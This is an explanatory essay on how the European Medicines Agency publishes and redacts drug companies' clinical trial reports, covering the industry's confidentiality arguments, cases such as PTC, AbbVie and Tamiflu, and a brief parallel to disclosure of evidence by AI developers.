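# Redacting confidential information from published drug submissions, and what it teaches about publishing evidence from AI developers

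## What drug companies submit and how the public gets to see it

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is the European Union body that assesses medicines for approval across the Union. A company that wants to sell a new medicine there applies to the agency for permission, called a marketing authorisation, and submits long reports on its trials of the medicine in people. Since October 2016 the agency has published many of these reports on a public website. Before publication, the company blacks out, or redacts, passages that would reveal confidential business information, and removes or alters details that could identify trial participants. The agency keeps the full text. Drug companies, researchers and the agency have disagreed for more than a decade about how much a company may remove and on what grounds, and several of their disputes have gone to court.

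### The application and the clinical study report

Applications follow the common technical document, a format that regulators and industry agreed internationally. The quality part describes how the company makes the medicine and checks its composition, and another part reports the laboratory and animal studies. The clinical part presents the evidence from human trials at three levels of detail. According to EMA's overview page, *Clinical data publication*, the clinical overview is a critical analysis of the evidence and its implications, and the clinical summary is a longer factual digest. The reports on the individual trials give the most detail.

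Each of these is a clinical study report, the full report of one trial. It combines the clinical and statistical description of the study with its results and analyses, as Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk explain in *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* (2023). The text follows an international template that covers the background to the trial (including any agreements with regulators about its design), the objectives, the measures of benefit and harm, the reasoning behind the number of participants, the results and the adverse events. Three of the appendices matter a good deal to an outside reader: the trial protocol with all its amendments, a blank copy of the form investigators used to record each patient's data, and the documentation of the statistical methods. With these, a reader can compare what the company planned to measure with what it reported.

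In the first year of publication, the EMA released 1.3 million pages from 54 applications, or roughly 24,000 pages per application.

Still, a clinical study report summarizes a larger body of data, the separate records of each trial participant, known as individual patient data. The EMA does not publish these records as datasets. When it adopted its publication policy, it postponed their publication to a second phase, which it had still not carried out when Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk wrote in 2023.

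The application goes to the agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), whose members come from the national medicines agencies. One national agency leads the assessment as rapporteur, and a second works with it as co-rapporteur. The assessors send the company a list of questions at day 120 of the procedure and a list of outstanding issues at day 180, and the company may file further clinical documents with its answers. The committee then adopts an opinion, and the European Commission makes the formal decision.

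The EMA then publishes the European public assessment report, which explains the scientific grounds for approving or refusing the medicine. An outsider who reads only this report has the regulator's interpretation of the evidence and little means of checking it. The agency accepted this point when it drew up its publication policy. One aim of the current version, *European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data for medicinal products* (2019), is to let third parties verify the original analysis and examine and challenge the regulator's positions.

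### Three routes to the public

Trial evidence reaches people outside the agency in three ways, each with its own legal basis. The table follows the scheme in *Showcasing EMA's Clinical Data Publication and use by researchers*, by Henry-Eude (2025), head of the EMA's transparency department.

| Route | Legal basis | What it covers | Who gets it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on request | Access to Documents Regulation, which the EMA applies through its Policy 0043 | Any document the EMA holds | The person who asked, after the EMA has examined the request |
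| Publication on the EMA's own initiative | Policy 0070 | Clinical reports in applications to the EMA, wherever the trials took place | Registered users of a website, after the procedure has ended |
| Trial database | Clinical Trials Regulation | Trials conducted in the EU, whether or not the medicine ever reaches the market | Everyone, from the decision on the trial onwards |

The request route is the oldest and has the widest scope. Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001, the Access to Documents Regulation, gives the public a right to documents that EU institutions hold. One exception, in Article 4(2), requires an institution to refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. People can request documents that the EMA does not publish on its own initiative, such as clinical reports from applications that predate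 its publication policy. However, a requester has to know what to ask for, and the agency sends the result only to that person.

Under Policy 0070, the agency publishes the clinical overview, the clinical summary and the study reports with the three appendices without anyone having to request them. It does this whether the Commission approved the medicine, refused it, or made no decision because the company withdrew its application. The agency publishes only after the procedure has ended, to protect its own deliberations and the Commission's from outside pressure, but preparation starts earlier. According to the timetable that Quigley (2023) presented to industry on the agency's behalf in *Transparency*, the EMA invites the company at day 121 of the assessment to prepare its redactions. The company must submit its proposal no later than 30 days after the committee's opinion, the review takes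 at most 84 days, and the reports are due on the website within 120 days of the opinion. Anyone who registers can read them on screen, and users who also identify themselves can download them for non-commercial research.

The policy does not cover manufacturing data, animal studies, or trials that independent investigators ran on an approved medicine and never sent to the agency. It also leaves out medicines that companies bring to market through national agencies, where access has depended on the country. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk cite research from 2018 and 2019 in which the German, Finnish and Polish regulators refused to hand over clinical study reports on grounds of confidentiality.

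The trial database organises documents by trial rather than by marketing application. The Clinical Trials Regulation, Regulation (EU) No 536/2014, has applied since 31 January 2022 and requires sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for a trial, to file their documents in this single database, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). Sponsors upload two versions of a document at the same time, a complete one for the assessors and one for publication without confidential or personal information. The public can find the protocol there, the decision on the trial, and a summary of the results with a version for lay readers. If the trial later forms part of an application for marketing authorisation, the public can also find the clinical study report there. EMA (2024) reported that sponsors had submitted ten thousand trial applications through CTIS by the end of 2024.

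Policy 0070 and CTIS cover some of the same trials, but each also covers trials that the other does not. If a company runs a trial only in the United States and relies on it in an EU application, the EMA publishes the report under Policy 0070, but CTIS has no record of the trial unless it belongs to an agreed plan for testing the medicine in children. If a company tests a drug in France and then abandons it, CTIS holds the protocol and the summary results, but Policy 0070 does not apply because the EMA never receives an application. A trial that takes place in the EU and supports an application there can fall under both, and the EMA has had to look for ways to avoid publishing the same report twice.

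### Two reasons for a missing passage

Boxes in two colours cover the redacted parts of reports on the EMA's website. A black box with a red "CCI" label hides commercially confidential information, meaning non-public information whose disclosure may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest or competitive position. A light blue box with a black "PPD" label hides protected personal data, such as details that could identify a patient.

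The company proposes both sorts of redaction, but the requirements differ. It has to justify commercial redactions to the agency, which considers clinical data generally not confidential and makes exceptions in limited circumstances. For personal data, the company chooses a method of anonymisation, which means changing or removing data so that nobody can identify the participants. It describes the method and its effect on the usefulness of the data in a separate anonymisation report, which the EMA also publishes. Criticism of one sort of redaction therefore does not necessarily apply to the other. A black box protects the company's commercial interests, while a blue box protects the privacy of patients, who have a right to it under EU law and are not party to the dispute.

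### From refusal to publication, and a long interruption

Until 2010 the EMA generally refused requests for documents from a company's application. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk note that this included unpublished trial reports and their protocols. After Policy 0043 took effect in December 2010, the agency began releasing reports, but only in response to individual requests.

The EMA's Management Board adopted Policy 0070 on 2 October 2014. The policy covered new applications submitted from 1 January 2015, and applications to extend existing authorisations from 1 July 2015. The EMA opened the website with the first reports on 20 October 2016. In the website's first year, the EMA counted 3,641 users and published material on 50 medicines. Between October 2017 and May 2018 it published material on an average of six applications a month, and it reached its hundredth application on 29 May 2018.

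Two months later, EMA stopped starting new publication procedures. *Brexit preparedness* (2018), a press release of 1 August, announced that from that day the agency would finish only the packages that companies had submitted by the end of July. The United Kingdom was leaving the EU, so the agency had to move from London to Amsterdam in March 2019, and it expected to lose about 30% of its staff. Some employees did not want to relocate, and Dutch employment rules prevented the agency from keeping a further 135 who were on short-term contracts. The agency chose to protect the assessment and supervision of medicines and to cut back elsewhere.

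Later EMA documents date the suspension to December 2018. Most likely, the last new procedure began in August and the remaining work ended in December, although the agency has also given August as the date of the whole suspension.

In October 2018 the agency still scheduled the cuts to last until 30 June 2019 (EMA, 2018), but for most medicines publication did not resume for another four years. This is partly because Policy 0070 is the agency's own decision, made under a general duty of transparency in the regulation that established it, so the agency could suspend it. The agency cannot suspend the right to request documents, which comes from EU legislation.

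In September 2020 the agency reinstated the policy for COVID-19 medicines alone. EMA's *EU regulators fully uphold transparency and independence standards for COVID-19 treatments and vaccines* described maximum transparency as a precondition for trust in the regulatory system. On 30 October the agency published 64 documents on Veklury (remdesivir), an antiviral drug, and Health Canada, the Canadian regulator, released the same data that day. By then the official reason for withholding data on other medicines had changed. EMA's *Extra transparency measures for COVID-19 vaccines and therapeutics* attributed the original suspension to the agency's move, and its continuation to the demands of the pandemic and a shortage of staff.

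Under this exception, the agency published 742 documents on COVID-19 medicines in 2022 alone, with more than 200,000 pages (Quigley, 2023, *Policy 0070 relaunch*). So it could still run the process when it gave publication priority. The agency said it lacked the staff to do the same for other medicines, and nothing in the record suggests that a court or a change in the law prevented it.

In December 2022 the Management Board agreed to a gradual restart. The first step covered only initial applications for new active substances, including those that failed or that the company withdrew. It applied to medicines on which the committee gave an opinion from September 2023. The first packages appeared in January 2024.

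That left the medicines approved during the years of suspension. *Legacy procedures* (Fernández López, 2024) put the backlog at more than 1,800 procedures and laid out two options. The agency could work through the backlog in chronological order or by a priority list, which would take many staff and might still leave the public waiting for the reports it most wanted. Or it could publish a package whenever somebody requested it. The board chose the second option in December 2024, so the EMA publishes packages from those years only if someone asks. Anyone can request one through a web form, and the EMA posts the result on its website for everybody.

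The scope widened again with opinions from May 2025. As the agency sets out in EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025), it now publishes the clinical reports behind three kinds of application:

- new applications for marketing authorisation, including those for medicines without a new active substance;
- line extensions, in which a company adds, for example, a new strength or form of an existing medicine;
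- extensions of indication, in which it seeks approval for a new use.

The policy also covers medicines for a new public health emergency. It excludes generics (copies of an approved medicine), hybrids (which differ from the original in some respect, such as strength, and rely partly on its data) and biosimilars (close equivalents of a biological medicine). According to a law firm's note on LexBlog, these applications usually contain limited clinical data, so the loss to readers may be small. The scope is still narrower than in the agency's first year of publication, which included both generics and biosimilars.

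### Why the case matters for AI

This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because evidence about the most capable AI models is produced in a similar way. The companies that train these models, called frontier AI developers, test their own products, hold the detailed results and, within disclosure laws that are still new, decide much of what outsiders can read. Drug companies also run and write up the trials used to judge their products, but a public authority receives the full report before a drug goes on sale, and the dispute is over what everyone else may see. Since 2010, the EMA, drug companies and the courts have been working out how much of a firm's evidence can become public and who should decide when the firm objects.

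## The companies' case for confidentiality

Clinical trials are the slowest and most expensive part of developing a medicine. A company pays for them because it expects to sell the medicine without direct competition for long enough to recover the cost. A rival that can read the full trial report for free gets part of the benefit without paying, which economists call free-riding. The companies argue that if free-riding becomes easy, they will have less reason to invest and patients will have fewer new medicines.

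PTC Therapeutics made most of the industry's arguments in one dispute. The company sells Translarna (ataluren), a medicine for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a rare muscle-wasting disease. In July 2015 another drug company asked the EMA for the report of the main trial behind Translarna's authorisation. PTC wanted the agency to keep the whole report confidential and refused to propose redactions to individual passages. The General Court (2018), the lower of the two EU courts that heard the dispute, ruled against PTC and answered its arguments one by one.

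### The protection companies already have

The maker of a generic normally shows that its product is equivalent to the original medicine and relies on the original company's trial data instead of repeating the trials. Data exclusivity is a period in which it may not rely on that data. Roussakis (2023), in *Pharmaceutical Data Exclusivity in the Light of Access to Clinical Data*, describes the EU rule as 8+2+1. For eight years after the original authorisation, nobody can apply for approval of a generic. For the next two years, regulators can approve one, but its maker cannot put it on the market. The original company can gain an eleventh year, for example by winning approval for a new use with a significant clinical benefit over existing treatments. Medicines for rare diseases, such as Translarna, have their own ten-year period in which a similar medicine generally cannot enter the market.

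As Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk point out, EU data exclusivity protects trial data whether or not they are public, so a rival cannot use a published report to get a generic approved in the EU any sooner. Roussakis lists the United States, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and South Korea among the other markets where exclusivity still applies after publication.

The international minimum, set by Article 39(3) of the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, is weaker. The article applies when a government requires undisclosed test data to approve a medicine containing a new chemical entity and the data took considerable effort to produce. The government must then protect the data against unfair commercial use. It must also keep them from disclosure, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or the government has taken steps to prevent unfair commercial use. But the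 article sets no period of protection, and Roussakis notes that it does not oblige countries to grant data exclusivity.

PTC argued that Article 39(3) of the TRIPS agreement supported treating its entire report as confidential. The General Court replied that the agreement does not give intellectual property absolute precedence over disclosure. In the court's view, the EU meets its obligation by granting data exclusivity and withholding the parts of an application that really are commercially confidential.

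Companies also appeal to more general rights. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, including intellectual property, and the freedom to conduct a business, and the EU treaties forbid officials to reveal business secrets. PTC complained that the EMA had not considered fundamental rights before deciding to release the report. But the Charter also contains a right of access to documents, and the Access to Documents Regulation reconciles the two by making an exception for commercial interests. An appeal to property or business secrecy therefore depends on the factual question of what harm releasing a particular passage would do.

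### Filing a published report abroad

Companies fear that once their reports are published, a rival could submit them to a regulator in a country with weaker data protection and win approval there without running any trials.

Suppose that a company obtains EU authorisation for a new medicine and the EMA publishes the trial reports. A rival then uses those reports to apply for approval of its own version in a country that, unlike the EU, the United States and Japan, has no data exclusivity to block the application. TRIPS might not help the first company, because it places duties on governments, and the company would have to rely on that country's own law. A government that protects only undisclosed data, as the text of Article 39(3) allows, could also answer that these data are now public. The companies have a real grievance here, since the EU's decision to publish could weaken their protection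 elsewhere.

The terms of use on the EMA's website forbid anyone to use a report to support a marketing application anywhere in the world, and the company that submitted the report can enforce them directly, according to Mulryne (2019), in *Transparency of pre-clinical and clinical trial data in the EU*, a practice note for lawyers. The company would first have to find out who downloaded the report. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk write that the EMA has historically declined to identify users, although the agency has said that a court may order it to. The terms also bind only the person who accepted them, so they would not stop another firm that got the file from that person. The EMA watermarks the pages to discourage such use but takes no responsibility for what users do.

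If the rival had instead requested the report under Policy 0043, it would not have had to accept any terms. The EMA maintains that releasing a document does not license anyone to exploit it. The first company might therefore still have a copyright claim, but it would have to pursue it in the other country's courts.

A patent in that country would stop the rival from selling its copy, even if the regulator approved it. Without a patent, the rival's main difficulty is missing information. The EMA doesn't publish manufacturing data or individual patient records, and in PTC's case it also removed the method for measuring the drug's concentration. The General Court found nothing to suggest that the released text alone would make approval in a third country easier to obtain.

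Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk give a different reply, which is that most countries with weak data protection do not require a detailed dossier anyway. Their example is India, where draft guidance from 2011 suggested that approval rested largely on earlier approval in places such as the EU or the United States. A rival could seek approval there without the report. Publication could harm the first company only in a country that requires full trial reports, accepts another company's reports, and protects the first company with neither exclusivity nor a patent. PTC gave the court no specific argument that this danger was real in any country.

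Neither the judgment nor Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk describe a case in which a rival used a published report to win approval. It could have happened without anyone noticing, because a company may never see what its rival filed abroad. Still, after years of litigation, the industry would probably have produced a good example if it had one.

### What a competitor can learn

There is better evidence that competitors read the reports. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk cite research from 2013 that found drug companies, lawyers and consultants, rather than academics, had made most of the early requests to the EMA. When the agency surveyed users of its website eight months after the launch, people from the industry said they used the reports to compare their companies with others and to track competitors' activities.

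PTC argued that its trial report would give competitors a "road map" to their own authorisation. Control-group results in such a report indicate how well the standard treatment works, and the criteria for admitting patients and the record of adverse events can help a competitor plan a faster trial. Mulryne describes a related worry about withdrawn applications. A company often intends to submit the same data again after further work, but the EMA publishes the reports in the meantime.

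The General Court rejected PTC's argument because PTC had not shown anything new in its models, assays or methods, and the trial followed published guidelines and used know-how widely available to scientists. The EMA had already removed PTC's discussions with the US regulator about the trial's design, along with details of materials, equipment and exploratory assays. A competitor would still have to develop its own medicine and run its own trials.

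PTC made a narrower argument about rare diseases. A similar medicine can enter the market during the ten years of exclusivity if its maker shows that it is clinically superior, and PTC feared that its report would help a competitor do this. The court answered that a competitor could not put together a complete report on its own product from PTC's data. That is true, but a report can save a competitor time and money without replacing its trials. The court's finding that PTC's methods were standard is more convincing, though it may not apply to a trial with an original design.

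The companies argued that a compilation can be confidential even if no single passage in it is secret. PTC said that it had followed an inventive strategy in assembling its data, study design and analysis, so that "the whole is more than the sum of its parts". Article 39(2) of TRIPS gives this argument some support, because it recognises that the precise configuration of information may be secret even when people in the field know the components. If the argument succeeded, redaction would be of little use, because removing a few passages would leave most of the compilation intact.

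The General Court called PTC's claim too vague. Some of the report's contents were already public in the EMA's assessment report, and PTC had to show that combining them with the unpublished material would harm its commercial interests. A company that can explain what a competitor would infer from the combination could still make this argument. PTC also objected to the work of redacting a long report line by line, but the court held that the amount of work does not justify refusing access.

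The companies persuaded Advocate General Hogan, an independent adviser to the EU's highest court. *Clinical Trial Data Are Presumptively Confidential, Opines EU Advocate General* (Kelly and Ewert, 2019) reported that he recommended the court presume clinical trial data to be confidential. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, he thought this consistent with the market exclusivity that EU law grants to the first company on the market. The court did not follow his recommendation when it dismissed PTC's appeal in 2020.

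### Patents and early disclosure

In Europe, an inventor can patent only what is new and not obvious given the prior art, which is everything public before the filing date, including the inventor's own publications. *Revised rules for transparency in EU clinical trials* (2024), a note by the patent attorney firm Carpmaels, warns companies that their own trial disclosures can count as prior art. For example, a company that describes a new dosing schedule in a trial protocol might be unable to patent the schedule after the protocol is published.

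The risk is greater in the trial database than under Policy 0070. For most trials beyond the first phase, CTIS makes the protocol public as soon as a member state decides on the trial, which may be years before the company applies to sell the medicine. PHUSE's *Protecting Commercially Confidential Information (CCI)* (2026), a white paper by an industry working group, lists doses, release properties and exploratory endpoints (outcomes measured to generate ideas for later research) among the details a company may still want to patent at that stage. A sponsor can ask the EMA to take down a document published by mistake, but taking it down does not restore the lost novelty.

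The usual reply is that companies should file for patents earlier. Carpmaels recommends filing before trials start, and Mulryne recommends filing before a company submits documents to the EMA. But a patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so filing early uses up part of that time before the medicine can be sold. The company may also not yet know which dose works.

The patent argument has the clearest legal mechanism of all the industry's arguments. PHUSE also refers to recent patent cases as evidence of the danger, but does not identify them. The argument applies only to unpatented technical details, and only until the company files for a patent. It does not justify permanently withholding a trial's results or its record of adverse events.

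### Candour and investment

PTC also argued that confidentiality encourages companies to give the regulator full and frank information, because they may explain less if they expect competitors to read every sentence. The General Court rejected this as a ground for presuming reports confidential, reasoning that the legislature had implicitly accepted that the authorisation procedure could work without such a presumption. EU law also requires companies to submit their trial results, so they cannot lawfully leave out bad ones.

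Companies have some freedom in how they write what they must submit. PHUSE recommends a "disclosure-first" approach, in which authors involve lawyers during drafting and include only necessary information in the protocol. They might write "dose 1" and "dose 2" instead of repeating the figures, or move unpublished results to the investigator's brochure, a separate document about the drug. PHUSE concedes that authors must balance these methods against the need for scientific explanation. Mulryne likewise advises companies to keep confidential information out of EMA submissions as far as possible.

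The companies' prediction is plausible, and some of their advisers encourage the behaviour it describes. But neither document measures how far companies have followed the advice or shows that regulators have received worse evidence as a result. When authors move details to the investigator's brochure, the public loses that information, but the regulator's assessors can still read it.

The evidence on investment is indirect. Roussakis reports that companies developed and registered more medicines for rare diseases after the EU introduced market exclusivity for them in 1999. This suggests that companies respond to a protected period of sales, but it does not show that they also need their trial reports to stay secret. The General Court similarly found that releasing PTC's report did not defeat the purpose of exclusivity, which is to let a company recover its investment.

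### What the industry proposed instead

In July 2013, while the EMA was preparing its publication policy, the industry's two main trade associations offered an alternative that would still have allowed some disclosure. They were PhRMA, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, and its European counterpart EFPIA, the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations. Pink Sheet (2013), a trade publication, described both as adamantly opposed to the EMA's plan.

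Under their principles, companies would publish the synopsis of each report once a medicine was approved, with confidential passages redacted. Qualified researchers could request the full reports and anonymised patient data. Applicants would have to describe their research plan, their funding and any conflict of interest, including any possible competitive use of the data. The companies would thus keep some control over who received the evidence and for what purpose.

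The proposal addresses the fear of free-riding by letting a company turn away competitors. It also gives the company a say in whether outsiders may check its claims. *EFPIA-PhRMA’s principles for clinical trial data sharing have been misunderstood* (Doshi, 2013), a letter to the *BMJ* from a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, objected that press reports had made the principles look more progressive than they were. Among other things, it disputed reports that all member companies had agreed to let independent panels judge data requests.

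More recent proposals focus on redaction. PHUSE recommends that each company keep a central library of its confidential information, record when each item becomes public, and apply the same decisions in the EU and Canada. The paper is good evidence of what companies want to protect. Its list for early trials is broad and includes future development plans, new biomarkers, specialist suppliers and the stopping rules of trials that change course as results come in. The list for authorised medicines is shorter, with items such as suppliers of raw materials, the exact formulation, laboratory methods and manufacturing details. PHUSE advises that by the time a company prepares its study reports for publication, it should claim only what is genuinely sensitive and be able to justify each claim, whereas PTC had claimed its entire report.

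## The researchers' case for publishing trial reports

Researchers request trial reports to check whether a medicine works and how often it harms people, and they argue that no company should keep evidence on those questions secret. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) gives two ethical reasons. The public takes and pays for approved medicines, so it should have complete information about them. Trials are also experiments on people, who take part on the assumption that the results will add to medical knowledge, and a company that withholds the full results lets them down.

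Some researchers say that trial results contain nothing commercially sensitive. A company can rebut this factual claim by showing how a rival would profit from a particular passage. Researchers also say that patients' health matters more than a company's sales. Under the Access to Documents Regulation, this is an appeal to an overriding public interest, which would justify publication even if the company lost money.

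### What journal articles leave out

A journal article compresses a trial into a few pages, while the full report can be thousands of times as long. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* (2012) describes how IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medicines, checked documents from 268 studies for 12 items that a reader needs to judge a trial, such as how the investigators assigned patients to treatments and what adverse events occurred. IQWiG found complete information on 90% of the items in the full reports and on 46% in the journal articles. It had articles for 192 studies and full reports for only 101, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is too wide for this mismatch to explain all of it.

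The missing details can change the assessment of a drug. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* (Ferran and Nevitt, 2019) reviewed thirteen papers based on full reports. In one, Eyding and colleagues found that published data overestimated the benefit of the antidepressant reboxetine over a placebo by up to 115% and underestimated its harms.

Full reports also contain narratives, short accounts of what happened to individual patients. Maund and colleagues used them to study duloxetine as a treatment for urinary incontinence. One patient's "nervous breakdown" was coded as a mental disorder, and eight adverse events in five patients appeared only in the narratives. Their overall conclusion about the drug still matched that of an earlier review of published data. Ferran and Nevitt also warn that their sample was selective, mostly studies that had changed earlier conclusions, and that the manufacturers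 had disputed several of the findings.

### Oseltamivir

The dispute over oseltamivir, an influenza drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu, did the most to make full trial reports a public issue. In 2003 Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten trials that Roche had run in the late 1990s and concluded that the drug reduced hospital admissions and complications of influenza. Health authorities in the United States, Europe and Australia made similar claims, and Doshi and colleagues traced most, perhaps all, of these claims to the 2003 article. The US had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the drug before the 2009 influenza pandemic.

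The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of the same trials and disagreed. It required Roche to state on the label that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications, and it cited the company for claiming otherwise. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* (2011) points out that the EMA approved product information reporting a significant reduction. Outsiders had little evidence beyond the journal literature for judging which regulator was right.

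Reviewers from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, asked Roche for the data in 2009. In December of that year, after they had used the *BMJ* to question the claim about complications, Roche publicly promised the full reports of the ten trials "within the coming days". Over the next year and a half it supplied about 3,200 pages of extracts. Its reasons for refusing the rest kept changing. It said that another group was already doing a similar analysis, that the reviewers had declined to sign a confidentiality agreement (which would have obliged them to hide even the agreement's existence), that some of them lacked independence, that they already had all the detail they needed, and that examining detailed evidence was the regulators' job. Roche also demanded to see their plan of analysis, which the reviewers accepted as reasonable. They sent the plan in December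 2010 but still did not get the reports.

The EMA was quicker, giving the reviewers 16 reports within about four months of their application in January 2011. The reports ran to 25,453 pages and had no redactions. But the agency did not have the full reports of at least 15 other Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked Roche for them, so the right of access to its files did not help the reviewers get those reports.

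The reviewers learned from these documents of serious adverse events in trials whose published articles had reported none. They could also see what the placebos contained and why investigators sometimes counted pneumonia as a complication of influenza and sometimes as an adverse event. That choice directly affects whether the drug appears to prevent complications. Doshi and colleagues say they found no commercially sensitive information in the reports, though researchers are not the best judges of what a rival company would find useful.

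The full analysis appeared in April 2014, more than four years after Roche's promise. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, reviewed the evidence on Tamiflu and related drugs from full reports of published and unpublished trials. For the companion paper in the *BMJ*, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children*, the group obtained reports of 83 trials from the EMA and Roche and included 20 of the trials in the formal analysis. In adults, Tamiflu shortened the time to first relief of symptoms by 16.8 hours. Evidence of an effect on complications or the spread of the virus was limited because such events were rare and the trials had design problems.

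The argument continued. According to a 2016 overview, *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, both sides accepted that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day. The overview also cited observational studies that consistently suggested fewer deaths among severely ill patients, for whom there were no suitable randomised trials, and it recommended keeping stockpiles for them. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* repeats the charge that governments wasted billions of euros. The full reports do not prove that, since a stockpile can be sensible insurance even if it goes unused in a mild pandemic. But they do show that governments had relied on a weakly supported claim about complications when they bought the drug, and that few people outside Roche and the regulators could have known how weak the evidence was.

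### The complaint behind the 2010 policy

The reviewers could use the EMA route in 2011 because other researchers had fought for access. In June 2007 researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Denmark asked the EMA for the trial reports and protocols of two anti-obesity drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. They wanted to analyse the trials themselves because companies often reported trials in a biased way. The EMA refused, to protect the manufacturers' commercial interests. In October the researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies and can recommend remedies but not impose them.

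The EMA argued that competitors could use the reports to start developing a similar medicine and to work out a company's long-term strategy. It also said that redaction would take too much effort, because the documentation for one drug filled about 500 volumes. The researchers answered that they wanted only 15 trials. The Danish Medicines Agency had meanwhile agreed to release its reports on another anti-obesity drug, and the researchers received 56 of them, totaling 14,309 pages.

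In October 2009 the Ombudsman's staff inspected the files. The seven orlistat trials took up 33 volumes. The EMA considered even the tables of contents confidential, but the staff found nothing in the documents about the drugs' composition or manufacture, or about marketing or development strategy. Nikiforos Diamandouros, then Ombudsman, concluded in May 2010 that the refusal was maladministration. In August, three years after the request, the EMA agreed to release the documents and said it would follow the same principles in future. When it announced Policy 0043 later that year, Diamandouros said in a press release that the agency had applied his recommendations more widely.

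He saw no commercial interest at stake, so he could decide the case without considering whether patients' welfare would have outweighed one.

### What AbbVie and the EMA blacked out

His successor, Emily O'Reilly, did take up that question, in an inquiry into the anti-inflammatory drug adalimumab. AbbVie sells it as Humira, which press reports ranked as the world's best-selling medicine in 2014. Someone had asked the EMA in 2012 for three trial reports, two of them on Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease. The EMA agreed in January 2013 to release them. AbbVie insisted that the reports were entirely confidential and won an interim court order blocking their release. The vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned the order that November because AbbVie had not shown that serious and irreparable harm was likely. The EMA and AbbVie then agreed on a redacted version, and AbbVie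 withdrew its case before the General Court ruled.

O'Reilly obtained the complete reports in 2014, compared them with the redacted ones and sent the EMA 75 questions. Her findings are in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR* (2016). The main reason given for redacting a passage was its "relevance to an ongoing development programme". For this and similar reasons, the EMA and AbbVie had removed information about testing methods, sample size calculations, the results of specific tests, and changes to the protocol and the statistics. The reports dated from 2007 or earlier, and O'Reilly doubted that development programmes from that time were still current.

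By the end of the inquiry, the EMA had released most of this text, because it reconsidered the redactions whenever someone made a new request. O'Reilly accepted the remaining redactions of personal data but objected to four sets of commercial redactions.

| Still blacked out | The EMA's reason | The Ombudsman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Two measurements in the procedure for handling blood samples | They were confidential, while the rest of the passage was already public | AbbVie seemed to have released very similar measurements, and information is not confidential merely because it is unpublished |
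| Results for subgroups of patients, such as smokers and non-smokers | AbbVie was working on dose adjustments for different subgroups | The tables showed how patients responded to the same dose |
| Results of tissue examinations | They would reveal a new dosing regimen that AbbVie was discussing with a regulator outside the EU | The tables compared points in time and contained nothing about different doses |
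| Lot numbers of the medicine | They could reveal where and when AbbVie made each batch | Every box on sale carries a lot number, and researchers may need it to link an effect to one batch |

The subgroup results mattered most to an outside reader. The EMA had released AbbVie's text about the tables but not the figures in them. For one table, the text reported no clinically important differences between subgroups. O'Reilly, who had seen the figures, thought some of them pointed to a different conclusion. AbbVie's interpretation may have been correct, since differences between small groups of patients often arise by chance, but the public could not check it without the figures.

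O'Reilly concluded that the EMA should check a company's claim that information relates to future development instead of taking its word for it. The agency should get enough current detail from the company to judge the claim itself, then ask whether the public interest outweighs any harm. She saw no sign that it had done this for each redaction. In her view, work on new treatments was the main legitimate reason for a commercial redaction, and perhaps the only one. She thought even these passages should become public eventually, and suggested that companies say in advance when.

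O'Reilly thought that, for information of clinical value, "public health should always trump commercial interests". This goes further than the Regulation, which requires an institution to weigh the two interests in each case. The EMA was free to disregard her view, since she closed the inquiry with suggestions and no finding of maladministration. She was broadly satisfied with the agency's progress and called its change of approach since the earlier inquiries a "paradigm shift".

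Two years earlier, the European Ombudsman (2014) had objected to the EMA's draft of Policy 0070, saying that researchers had to be able to download, save, print and reuse the data. The final policy does allow downloads for research. Röttger-Wirtz (2018), in *The EMA Access to Documents Policy put to Trial*, describes how the Ombudsman criticised the agency for redacting too much while companies took it to court for releasing too much.

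### What requesters receive

Doshi and Jefferson, two of the Tamiflu reviewers, kept a log of their dealings with the EMA. In *Open data 5 years on* (2016), they analysed 12 requests they had made under Policy 0043 between January 2011 and May 2015. The requests covered trial reports on antibiotics, vaccines and other medicines, along with animal studies and safety data.

The EMA initially refused four of the 12 requests, partly because of pending court cases and an unfinished regulatory procedure, but reversed three of these refusals on appeal. It sent documents for 11 requests, about 118,700 pages in total. The nine requests it had completed by June 2015 took a median of 43 weeks, and the slowest took 186.

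Only the first release, the Tamiflu reports, came without redactions. In the other ten, the EMA's redactions were inconsistent and mostly covered names and other details that could identify researchers or patients. Some releases also lacked lot numbers, descriptions of laboratory procedures or the numbers of other studies. Doshi and Jefferson sometimes could not guess what had been redacted. Still, they judged that they had received what they asked for in eight cases and most of it in two more.

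Delay troubled the researchers more. The Tamiflu reports arrived in four batches that averaged 6,363 pages. In May 2014 the researchers requested reports on two vaccines and an antiviral. By June 2015 the EMA had sent 22 batches averaging 289 pages and had still not finished. The researchers had to reassemble reports from several files and had 15 working days to challenge the redactions in each batch. They lost some data and once repeated a request by mistake.

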